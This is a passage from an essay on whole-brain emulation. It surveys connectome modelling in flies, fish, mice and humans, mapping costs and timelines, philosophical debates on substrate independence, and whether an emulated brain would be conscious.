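Even the random network could walk roughly straight, which supports Brunton's warning. But it failed completely at sharp turns, and the real wiring did best at everything, so the connectome contributed something. The controller still isn't an emulation. Jin and colleagues also trained a set of numbers for every neuron, along with the networks that carry signals in and out, and the brain map they used leaves out the nerve cord, so the controller may steer well by means that no fly uses.

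*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) avoids the problem by leaving out the training. The modeller still has to choose values for whatever the map doesn't specify, and Liu's work on the fly's smell centre showed that those choices can determine whether the real wiring performs better than a shuffled version.

### Fish, mice and humans

The larval zebrafish may be the first vertebrate that researchers can emulate. It has about 100,000 neurons, and its body is transparent, so a microscope can record nearly the whole brain at once. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours while it reacted to moving patterns and flashes of light. They then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope, and Januszewski and Jain report that a preliminary version of the combined data is now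 public. But the recording took only about one sample per second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. A newer method takes more than 200 samples per second but has so far covered at most a third of the brain, in a single fish.

Most models of fish brains cover a single circuit. One contains about 3,000 neurons from the brainstem, including the circuit that holds the eyes steady. The model's wiring came from one fish, but it correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 others. This gives some support to the idea that function can be worked out from structure, at least in a circuit that varies little between individuals.

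So far, researchers have mapped, recorded and modelled only parts of the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The best recordings follow about a million neurons at once. Models cover regions such as a column of the visual cortex, which has 50,000 neurons according to Schons and 230,000 according to the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle.

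The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked 104 of them.

The Fudan University simulation has 86 billion neurons, but its designers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, and MRI can't show individual cells, let alone synapses. They ran the model for about five minutes of brain time, which takes about ten hours at 1/120 of normal speed. The project showed that existing computers can run a network of that size, but it gives no reason to believe that the network thinks, remembers or behaves like the researcher who was scanned.

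### What would a convincing test look like?

An obvious first test of a brain model is to have it predict neural activity that its makers did not use to build it. One group trained a model on the fish recordings from eight kinds of visual experience and tested it on a ninth. The model predicted activity fairly well for the next moment but less well further ahead.

A model can predict activity well and still be wrong about its causes, as the worm model without peptides may have been. Suppose neuron A excites both B and C, and B always fires slightly before C. A model in which B excites C will predict C's activity perfectly. But if someone silences B, the real C will keep firing while the model's C stops. *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (2026) therefore recommends testing models on interventions that weren't in their training data, as well as on undisturbed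 activity. In 2023 a group of worm researchers proposed intervening on a large scale, by systematically stimulating the worm's neurons until they could describe how each one responds to its inputs. They expected this to take thousands of hours of experiments.

A good emulation should also learn. Worms come to prefer smells they have encountered with food, so an emulated worm with the same experience should acquire the same preference at about the same rate. The fly model that Liu tested is a small step in this direction. It learned, one after another, whether each of 60 smells was good or bad. In real flies, reward and punishment act through largely separate groups of dopamine neurons. Keeping these groups separate in the model improved its memory in 88 per cent of the plausible settings, and mixing them never helped.

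Each of these tests needs a control, such as the same model with shuffled wiring, tuned just as carefully. If the shuffled model does equally well, the result is not evidence that the real wiring matters.

Human-level AI would have to do much more than any of these models can. Zanichelli and colleagues rate a model's learning on a scale from seconds to years, and its behaviour on a scale from simple reflexes to sensible responses in unfamiliar situations. An emulation that could do an ordinary job would have to be near the top of both scales.

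### What mapping costs

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. Schons expects a new fly map to cost a few hundred thousand dollars in total once software can do nearly all the checking.

Mouse neurons are much larger and more branched than fly neurons. Checking one takes a person 40 hours or more and costs about $1,000, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for checking.

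Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough, because of three advances. Researchers can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses. They can label each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes the neuron easier to follow from one image to the next. And PATHFINDER, a program from Google, reduces the amount of human checking by a factor of about eighty.

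The checking software can't produce the whole saving. Dividing Wellcome's figure for checking by 80 leaves about $90–260 million for that step, so the total would still be $290–560 million, more than half of it for imaging. To reach $100 million, the new microscopy must also make imaging much cheaper, and nobody has yet used it to map a whole mouse brain. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse map in the "low hundreds of millions", which seems easier to defend. The main American programme has a more cautious timetable, with the aim of scanning a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and having the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

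A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Schons estimates by simple extrapolation that the first complete human map would cost about $100 billion. To bring that down to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent.

### When might a human emulation arrive?

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, if funders provide about $100 million. If that works, a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons admits that these are loose guesses. The costs could be ten times higher, and the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years, to as late as the 2090s. The human budget is also lower than Schons's own estimate for the first human wiring map at current prices, so it depends on mapping continuing to get cheaper.

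In May 2026 the Allen Institute gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the fish and "a few decades" for a human. One of its scientists, Anton Arkhipov, wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation with Schons, so this isn't independent support. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a much later median date of 2125.

Progress so far suggests that the later dates are more likely. In 1989, Merkle allowed a few decades for a complete map of the human brain. Those decades have passed, and researchers have mapped less than a millionth of it. But Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff could make a large difference.

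AI has already removed much of the work of tracing neurons, and it might also help researchers infer what a neuron does from its shape and molecules. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because much of the work is cutting, staining and imaging tissue, which takes time however good the software is. That is a good reason to expect delays in the laboratory. But at the current rate of progress, machine learning will probably produce human-level AI well before anyone emulates a human brain, and AI systems may then do much of the remaining research.

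## Can the brain's work be done in a different material?

Brain emulation assumes that a program on silicon chips can do the work of a network of living cells, such as recognising a face or planning a journey. This assumption, called substrate independence, is used here as a claim about function and not about whether the program would be conscious.

People use "substrate independence" for claims of different strength. The strongest is that any material will do. Putnam, the philosopher most responsible for the idea, once wrote that people could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter. Taken literally, this claim is false, since nobody could build a memory out of steam, whose parts don't stay where they are put. Defenders usually mean any material that someone could organise in the right way, which leaves open which materials those are. A weaker claim is that some non-biological material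 will do, and a more specific one is that a digital computer will do, given the right program and enough speed and memory.

Human-level AI depends at most on the modest claim that some other material can do the brain's work, since an AI need not be a digital computer. Emulating a brain in software depends on the claim that a digital computer can do that work. Human-level AI also only has to do the work as well as a brain does, and it can do so in a different way. Several objections to substrate independence are only about whether another material could work in the same way as a brain.

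### Functionalism and multiple realisability

Functionalists define hunger as whatever state results from missing meals, makes an animal look for food and goes away once the animal has eaten, whether or not neurons produce it.

In the 1960s many philosophers held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. Putnam objected in 1967 that if hunger were a particular state of the human brain, an octopus without that state could never be hungry. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that physically different creatures share some mental states. His view is called *multiple realisability*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind.

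This was an empirical claim, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists several recent critics who doubt that multiple realization is as common as Putnam's followers assumed. Two of them, Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, accept a case only if two systems do relevantly the same thing in relevantly different ways. A gas kettle and an electric kettle might qualify, but two kettles that differ only in color don't.

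William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raise the harder problem that philosophers may see the same mental state in different brains only because they describe minds loosely and brains in detail. Human and octopus brains differ in detail, but so do the two kinds of hunger, and described loosely, both the brains and the hunger are alike. Weiskopf (2020) replies by comparing early vision across species, arguing that distinct mechanisms produce the same functional properties even by the critics' own criteria. For AI, though, whether engineers can produce such cases matters more than whether evolution already has.

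### The same sum in three materials

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described information processing at three levels, which offer a way to say what physically different systems have in common. The *computational* level is what a system works out and why. The *algorithmic* level is how it represents the information and which steps it takes. The *implementation* level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps.

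To add 47 and 38 by hand, a person adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes down 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8.

A mechanical calculator has a wheel for units, set to 7, and a wheel for tens, set to 4. Turning the units wheel by eight teeth takes it past 9 and around to 5. As it passes 9, a pin pushes the tens wheel from 4 to 5. Turning the tens wheel by three more teeth brings it to 8.

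A chip stores 47 and 38 in binary, as 101111 and 100110. Starting from the right, its circuits add each pair of digits and any carried 1. They output 1 if the number of ones is odd, and carry 1 if there are at least two. The result is 1010101, binary for 85.

The person, the wheels and the chip all match at the computational level. The person and the wheels also use similar algorithms, since both work in tens and carry, while the chip represents the numbers differently. The three have almost nothing in common physically. Human-level performance requires a match with the brain only at the computational level, but an emulation must also match the brain's algorithm.

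Two systems have the same functional organisation only if they would also match on inputs they were not given. The philosophy blog iCog describes an objection, due to Searle, that someone can pair the states of any physical object with the steps of a program, so calling the mind a computer is uninformative. By such a pairing, the jostling molecules in a wall might "add" 47 and 38, as a calculator does. But if someone had entered 39 instead of 38, the calculator would have shown 86, and nothing in the wall would have changed to match.

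Marr did not think the levels were independent in practice. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao, 2022) quotes his remark that some algorithms suit some materials better than others. A brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has about as many connections as logic gates. Computers therefore often do one step at a time what brains do all at once.

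### Different circuits, same function

A small circuit in the lobster shows how much variation a function can tolerate. It produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which groups of neurons that control part of the stomach fire in bursts, one group after another. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They used five versions of two of the neurons, six versions of the third, and five or six strengths for each synapse. Trying every combination meant simulating

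5<sup>6</sup> × 6<sup>4</sup> = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20 per cent of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length, in 99 lobsters and accepted only circuits within two standard deviations of the average on all 15. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total. Every combination of model neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum.

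Very different combinations of settings can do the same job, although nearly 98 per cent of the combinations failed the strict test. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether real circuits vary as much as the models do.

Circuits that behave alike in normal conditions can also differ under stress. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 models of the same circuit with similar rhythms. When the researchers altered the models at random, some kept their rhythm through changes that disrupted others. All 100 were more sensitive to changes inside the neurons than to changes in the synapses. This is a problem for proposals to emulate a brain from its wiring alone.

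Birds and octopuses show that intelligence can arise in brains with different layouts. Birds lack the six-layered cortex that mammals use for much of their thinking, yet New Caledonian crows make tools, and ravens can choose a tool a day before they use it. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that a macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey, whose brain is about four times as large. An octopus has most of its roughly 500 million neurons in its arms.

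But none of these examples involves a different material. Crows, octopuses and lobsters all use living neurons with similar ion channels and chemical signals, whether for thinking or digestion. The evidence supports the view that the organisation of neurons can vary, but it doesn't show whether anything else can do their work.

### Devices that replace living parts

In 1999, a team at the University of California, San Diego tested that directly, again with the lobster. The team connected an electronic neuron, made from $7.50 in parts from an electronics shop, to 14 biological neurons from a spiny lobster, and it fell into rhythm with them. The team had deliberately damaged one of the lobster's neurons and put the device in its place, according to the team's account published by the American Physical Society. A simple circuit was enough because the voltage of each isolated neuron varied in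 only three or four independent ways.

That device was a purpose-built circuit, but a general-purpose computer has also taken a neuron's place. In the early 1990s, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues ran a model neuron on a Macintosh and connected it to a living neuron from the same kind of neural circuit, so that each influenced the other.

Mammalian neurons are harder to copy. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) built analog chips with electronic versions of individual ion channels. They set the channels' parameters using recordings of neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the circuits that control breathing. Over a wide range of injected currents, the chips responded almost exactly as the living cells did. This is good evidence that silicon can reproduce a neuron's electrical behaviour, but the experiment did not test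 a neuron's chemical effects on its neighbours.

The most successful device of this kind is the cochlear implant, which more than a million people have received. A healthy inner ear has about 3,500 hair cells that turn sound into nerve signals. The implant bypasses them, splits sound into frequency bands and stimulates the auditory nerve through about 22 electrodes. In a trial of 96 adults that Craig Buchman and colleagues reported in 2020, scores for recognising single words rose by about 40 percentage points within six months. The brain can evidently make good use of a crude substitute, though many users still find music disappointing. However, the implant replaces a sense organ, and it is still the brain that understands speech.

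A *hippocampal prosthesis* comes closer to replacing part of a thought process. Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in 2018 on eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains. The researchers recorded spikes in two connected areas of the hippocampus while the patients did a memory task. They fitted a mathematical model that predicted the second area's activity from the first's, then stimulated the second area with the pattern the model predicted for successful remembering. Performance improved by about 37 per cent on a short-term memory task and 35 per cent on a longer-term one.

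The name is misleading, because the device assisted a hippocampus that was still working, and nobody has yet replaced a human one. In earlier experiments, Theodore Berger's group used a drug to block activity in the hippocampus of rats, and a similar device restored their performance. The results in people are also uneven. In 2024 the same researchers reported testing a simpler method on 14 patients with several categories of image. Memory changed significantly in only 22 per cent of patient-category combinations, with almost two improvements for every decline.

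### Can brain function be separated from physical detail?

Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, doubts that the brain has separable levels. A word processor runs on many kinds of chip because engineers designed each layer of a computer to work regardless of the details of the layer below, but nobody designed the brain that way. Changes in the mind alter the brain's chemistry and structure, and those changes alter the mind in turn, which Schulman calls a "tangled hierarchy". A neuron might therefore not be a *black box*, a part replaceable by anything with the same inputs and outputs. Even if it is one, researchers must infer its specification from observation, because no designer can supply it, and they will make mistakes.

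He asks whether a copied processor that performed 99.9 per cent of its operations correctly would be good enough. At a billion operations per second, it would make a million errors a second, and most programs would soon crash. But the brain is less like a computer than this comparison implies. Brains work despite noisy neurons and occasional cell death, and the lobster circuits kept their rhythm across a wide range of settings.

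In a companion piece in The New Atlantis, Schulman accepts that brains may tolerate errors of this kind, but points out that nobody knows which details are safe to leave out. That is still largely true. Not knowing this makes emulation harder, but it doesn't show that only one material can do the brain's work. If two levels can't be separated, a model can include both. Schulman accepts that copying the brain at a low level may be possible. His main objection is that this would abandon AI's original aim of describing intelligence itself as a program.

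His evidence against that aim was AI's record up to 2009. He wrote that children's stories were still too difficult for computers, and that the longer such failures lasted, the more confident people should be that no procedure can fully describe the mind. Language models now understand children's stories easily, so by his reasoning people should now be less confident in that conclusion.

### The fine detail of living cells

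In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) argues that the idea of a perfect functional copy of a brain in another material makes no sense, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. An artificial neuron that responds a millisecond late does something slightly different. As more artificial parts replace living ones, the differences accumulate.

Living cells make such differences hard to avoid. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith points out that brains don't separate signalling from metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive. Nitric oxide, for example, affects how synapses change and moves between neurons, glial cells and blood vessels. Neurons also change with use, so one that receives the same stimulus repeatedly responds differently each time, a variation that engineers design chips to avoid.

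Chalmers replies that an artificial part only has to stay within the neuron's own range of random variation. Godfrey-Smith answers that this accounts for a single response but not for how small differences compound as the brain changes itself.

Errors compound more when they all go in the same direction. Suppose an artificial synapse should keep its strength over 100 uses. If each use makes it 1 per cent stronger, it ends up at about 2.7 times the right strength. If each error is equally likely to be 1 per cent up or down, it typically ends up within about 10 per cent of the right strength. So an emulation has to avoid errors that consistently go one way, and it could also copy the mechanisms that keep real neurons' activity within bounds. Random errors would make it drift from the original without necessarily making it less capable, as with the two runs of the emulated doctor.

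Godfrey-Smith also suspects that brains depend on electrical rhythms that extend across many cells, as well as on signals between neurons. He describes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object that flickered at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger one. When the researchers activated a reward circuit to make the smaller object attractive, the flies attended to it more, and a faster rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker.

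He therefore draws a different lesson from distant species than Putnam did. Brain layouts vary enormously, but similar rhythms appear in flies and people, so the shared properties of neurons may matter more than the layout. If he is right, a model with only spikes and synapses might have poor attention. That would be a reason to add the rhythms, which are voltages and currents that a computer can calculate.

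His conclusions are mainly about experience. He grants that a machine without a metabolism can genuinely perceive, learn and infer. In a later essay, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he suggests that nervous systems may make a big difference to feeling but only a fine-grained difference to cognition, which leaves room for human-level AI.

### Neurons with several jobs

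Cao argues that what a brain does limits what it can be made of, and that neurons do too many things at once for anything very different to replace them. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Dopamine is involved in learning from rewards and also affects blood flow. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but Cao thinks that probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does.

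The exchange of chemicals between cells is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace neurons one at a time in a living brain, as in a famous thought experiment about consciousness. A chip surrounded by living cells would have to release and absorb the right molecules, or its neighbours would stop working properly. In a complete emulation, the neighbours are simulated too, so the program can store the concentration of a molecule such as ATP as a number and only has to calculate its effect on each cell.

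Cao replies that such calculations can require too much computing power. Simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation. If thought depended on that much detail throughout the brain, no digital computer could emulate it in the time and space available. Most participants at the 2007 Oxford workshop expected much coarser models to be enough, but nobody has shown that they are. Even if Cao is right about digital computers, analog devices might still be able to emulate the brain.

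Cao also warns that even if an answer can take many forms, the process a person uses to find it may not work in many materials. A chess move, for example, is the same move whether someone speaks it, displays it or makes it on a board. The warning is correct, but human-level AI requires only the answers.

Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, but she has doubts about reproducing the full range of what a brain does in ordinary life. AI systems have since become competent across a much wider range of intellectual work, using artificial neurons that the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov calls "huge simplifications" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). A typical artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds them up and applies a simple rule to the total. It has no counterpart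 to ATP or a blood supply. The success of these systems shows that a great deal of intellectual work doesn't require the chemistry of living cells, though it doesn't show that the brain's own processes could run on silicon.

### Energy

The philosopher Paul Thagard argues that information processing depends on materials because it depends on energy, and energy use depends on materials. He admits that the argument isn't strictly deductive. For example, many kinds of battery can light a torch, even though the battery's chemistry affects how long it lasts.

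The argument is effective against the claim that any material will do. Thagard's example is a neural network made of toilet paper, which would be too slow and fragile, and use too much energy, to be useful. An animal that took that long to recognise predators would not survive, and a machine that took a year to answer a question would be useless in most jobs.

The case is less clear for silicon. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Thagard cites an estimate that an artificial neural network of the same size would need half a gigawatt on the computers of around 2020, which is 25 million times as much and about the output of a nuclear power station. Running it for a year would use about 4.4 terawatt-hours, or some $440 million of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would be absurdly expensive for one worker, but it doesn't make AI impossible in principle, as Thagard agrees.

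Energy use also depends on the chip's design. *Neuromorphic* chips, which imitate some features of neurons, save energy by keeping memory close to the circuits that use it and by sending signals only when an artificial neuron spikes. These chips are also made of silicon, so much of the saving comes from organising the same material differently, although Thagard counts their efficiency as evidence that materials matter.

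## Would a working copy of a brain have a mind?

If intelligence means performance, an emulation of an accountant's brain that does the job as well as the accountant is a human-level AI, whether or not it has a mind. But if the emulation has no experiences, deleting it harms nobody, and if the scan destroyed the accountant's brain, the accountant has died, even if the emulation behaves the same way. If the emulation does have experiences, making it repeat the same audit ten thousand times might be cruel. Even then, the accountant might not have survived, because the emulation could be a new person with the accountant's memories.

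Having a mind could mean understanding things or feeling them, and a system might do one without the other. In a January 2026 interview on the Mindscape podcast, Block distinguished *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what it is like to have an experience, from *access consciousness*, which is having information available for reasoning, decisions and reports. A working emulation would have access consciousness almost by definition. The dispute is about whether it would also have phenomenal consciousness, and whether it would understand anything.

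Researchers disagree widely about conscious machines in general. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent expected it by 2100.

### The Chinese room

Searle's best-known argument is about understanding. *Can Computers Think?* (Searle, 1984) describes a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. When people outside pass in more symbols, the person looks up their shapes in the rule book to find which symbols to pass back. To the people outside, these are questions and answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. The person still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that the person lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand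 Chinese either.

He also puts the argument more abstractly:

1. A computer program consists entirely of rules about the form of symbols (*syntax*).
2. Thoughts have meaning (*semantics*), because they are about things.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having thoughts.

The most common response, the *systems reply*, is that the person is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the whole system, like the person, has no way to get from symbols to meanings. In his original 1980 paper, he also imagined the person memorising the rule book and working outdoors, so that the person contains the whole system. He argued that the person would still understand no Chinese.

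Searle's answer assumes that if the person doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside the person does. If someone asks in Chinese where the speaker grew up, the memorised program might produce the answer "Chengdu", even though the person following its steps grew up in Leeds and doesn't understand the question. Such answers fit a second mind with its own memories at least as well as they fit the person's mind. Searle can't rule out a second mind by asking the person in English whether they understand Chinese, though the answers don't prove that there is one.

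### Simulating a Chinese speaker's brain

The 1980 paper also discusses a version closer to brain emulation, in which the program simulates each neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain instead of following rules about Chinese symbols. Searle replaces the rule book with a system of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. The person opens and closes valves according to instructions, and a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the person nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

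This version is less convincing than the original. The person working the valves does the job of the chemistry in a synapse, and no synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. So the person's inability to understand Chinese is not evidence about whether the whole system understands it.

Searle therefore has to rely on the claim that syntax is not enough for a mind. But a running emulation is a physical machine whose states cause one another, not just a set of rules. Chalmers has compared a program to a recipe, which is only marks on paper but produces a cake when someone follows it. Searle could answer that a cake also needs heat and ingredients, which the recipe only mentions, and that a mind likewise needs something from the brain that no program can supply, but he doesn't identify what that is.

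Searle accepts that people could build a thinking machine. He grants that an artificial copy of a person, identical molecule for molecule, would presumably think, since copying the causes should copy the effects. He calls his position *biological naturalism*. In the version discussed today, consciousness depends on properties of living brains that a program lacks.

### The China brain

Block's 1978 example concerns experience. In it, everyone in China gets a two-way radio and a short list of instructions, such as "if you receive these signals, send that one". The radios connect people to one another and to an artificial body, and each person does the work of a neuron. For an hour, the population has the same functional organisation as a human brain. If functionalism is true of pain, the nation as a whole feels pain when the body stubs its toe, in addition to anything its citizens feel. Block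 thought this very doubtful.

He was arguing against the claim that the right organisation is enough for experience. He did not deny that the system would behave correctly, so his example does not count against human-level AI by the performance standard.

This system is far from anything people have intuitions about. With 86 billion neurons and 1.4 billion people, each person would have to play the part of about 61 neurons. If neurons fire once a second on average and each has 7,000 incoming synapses, each person would receive about 430,000 signals for every second of brain activity. At one second per signal, simulating that second would take five days without sleep. The system may seem mindless partly because it is so slow and spread out. A brain might seem just as mindless if it were slowed down as much and enlarged until its neurons were the size of people.

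Putnam had tried to exclude such cases in advance. His 1967 definition of functionalism, restated in Kleiner's *Defining Biological Naturalism*, includes the condition that nothing able to feel pain has parts that separately have the organisation needed for pain. The citizens of China each have that organisation, so the nation can't feel pain under this definition. Block objected that the condition is arbitrary. He imagined tiny intelligent creatures that build imitation atoms. If these gradually replaced the ordinary atoms in someone's body, it would be odd to conclude that the person had stopped feeling pain. In any case, the condition wouldn't exclude an emulation on ordinary chips, because a transistor can't feel pain.

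### Storms and calculators

Searle also argues that nobody should expect a computer simulation of a mind to be a mind, since nobody expects a simulated storm to leave them wet or a simulated fire to burn down a house.

The usual reply is that some things are real when simulated. A comment under *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really adds, and that people can play real games on an emulated Atari console. A simulated storm has no water, but addition only requires getting from the right inputs to the right outputs by suitable steps.

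In a 2025 paper on artificial consciousness, the neuroscientist Anil Seth grants that simulating a computation produces a real computation, but argues that an emulation is guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is enough for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. Some people reply that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person caught in it. Seth answers that this assumes the simulated person can feel.

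On Mindscape, Block made the comparison more precise by talking about carrying out computations instead of simulating. A computer can carry out the computations that describe freezing without anything freezing. He thinks consciousness may be like that, but he accepts that there is a good case that a machine carrying out the computations involved in reasoning is reasoning. So the storm example, even as a leading critic uses it, doesn't rule out a machine that reasons. Seth similarly allows that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may be actual intelligence, because intelligence is mainly about what a system does.

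### Replacing neurons one at a time

The strongest positive argument that an emulation could be conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. *Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Like Moravec's story of the robot surgeon, the argument involves gradual replacement, but it gives a reason to think that the patient stays conscious:

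1. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a conscious person's brain with a silicon chip that responds to every possible input exactly as the neuron would.
2. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so the person behaves in the same way and describes their experiences in the same words.
3. The surgeon repeats this until the whole brain is silicon. The person's behaviour never changes.
4. If the silicon brain has no experiences, they must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually.
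5. They are unlikely to have vanished suddenly, because one neuron out of 86 billion would then make the difference between rich experience and none.
6. If they faded, then at some stage the person looks at a ripe tomato, has only a faint, washed-out experience, and sincerely reports a vivid red. The person reasons perfectly well but is wrong about almost everything they feel. Chalmers finds this very implausible too.
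7. So the person's experiences most likely stay the same.

In a companion argument, the surgeon installs a silicon copy of the brain's colour-vision circuits beside the originals, with a switch that determines which set is connected. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would make the tomato look red, then blue, then red again, and the person would never notice. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

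Chalmers concludes that systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences, but this does not imply that silicon can have that organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the conclusion would still be true if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to have the organisation that consciousness requires. Chalmers also limits his claim to the actual laws of nature, and accepts that fading qualia are logically possible.

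### Could experience fade unnoticed?

People can be wrong about their own experience. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see, but they also bump into furniture and invent explanations for it, so their reasoning is impaired as well as their sight. Chalmers's patient reasons normally, so these cases are poor evidence that the patient could be so badly mistaken.

A more serious problem is that noticing is something the brain does. To notice that the tomato looks paler, the patient has to form a new belief, hesitate or say something different. The chips prevent all of this by design, because every neuron receives the same signals as before. The patient would therefore not notice fading even if it occurred, so not noticing is no evidence that it didn't. Schwitzgebel (2010) makes this point about the switch in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He argues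 that it is not absurd to suppose introspection would miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same.

Someone who doubts that silicon brains are conscious won't be convinced when one reports seeing a vivid red. It is hard to see why they should trust the same report from a half-silicon brain, since the same pattern of signals produces it. Block therefore objects that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove.

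One problem with this reply is that if a brain would produce the belief "I see vivid red" whether or not anything looked red, people's beliefs about their own experience are true only by luck. In a comment on Mogensen's paper, one reader argues that it would be a surprising coincidence if such beliefs were accurate in the biological brain and false in its copy. Someone who thinks experience requires biology could answer that experience helps cause the belief in people, while something else plays that role in the copy. People's beliefs would then not be true merely by luck, but neither the copy nor anyone talking to it could find out that the copy was mistaken.

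Mogensen resists the argument differently, by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries, as baldness does, and that it depends on the activity of many neurons as a whole. On these assumptions, replacing neurons may make it indeterminate whether the person is conscious at all, rather than leaving them definitely conscious with faint experiences. There need then be no stage at which a definitely conscious person is badly wrong about their own experiences. Mogensen considers the second assumption the weakest part of his reply.

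The step about sudden vanishing is also open to challenge. Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, argue that a small change in the parts of a system can have an abrupt effect on the whole. For example, in a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a resting voltage of −70 millivolts and a threshold of −55, an input that would raise the voltage by 14.9 millivolts never causes a spike, but one that would raise it by 15.1 causes about 20 spikes a second. So consciousness might conceivably disappear at a single replacement. But the abrupt change in the neuron is a change in its behavior, whereas Chalmers's chips keep everything the brain does the same. Any threshold for consciousness would therefore have to lie in some property of living tissue that has no effect on the brain's signals.

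Finally, real chips might not match neurons closely enough. Seth relies on the arguments by Godfrey-Smith and Cao about chemistry, timing and electric fields. If the replacements change the person's behaviour, it isn't puzzling that their experience changes too. This is a good objection to claims about actual surgery, but it doesn't answer the hypothetical question of whether a sufficiently exact copy would be conscious.

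The argument therefore gives reason to think that an emulation would be conscious, but does not prove that one could be. Its greatest strength is that anyone who rejects it has to accept that what people experience can differ from what they believe they experience.

### Seth's case for living systems

Several leading scientific theories of consciousness imply that a faithful emulation would be conscious. In *global workspace theory*, a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems such as memory and planning. In *higher-order* theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. An emulation that copied the brain's processes would do both. *Everything and More* points out that whether a copied brain would have experiences depends on which theory of consciousness is correct.

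Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives the most developed recent case for a different view, that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Part of his case is that computation may not be enough for consciousness. Like Schulman, he thinks a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Neurons even seem to produce some spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so those spikes would help maintain the cell as well as carry signals.

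Seth's positive argument begins with perception. According to the *predictive processing* theory, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals it expects with those it receives, and revises its guesses to reduce the error. A person experiences the current best guess. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those about blood pressure. These predictions serve mainly to control the body, since the brain can make them come true by changing it. Seth thinks this is why emotions feel good or bad, as they reflect how well the body is staying alive.

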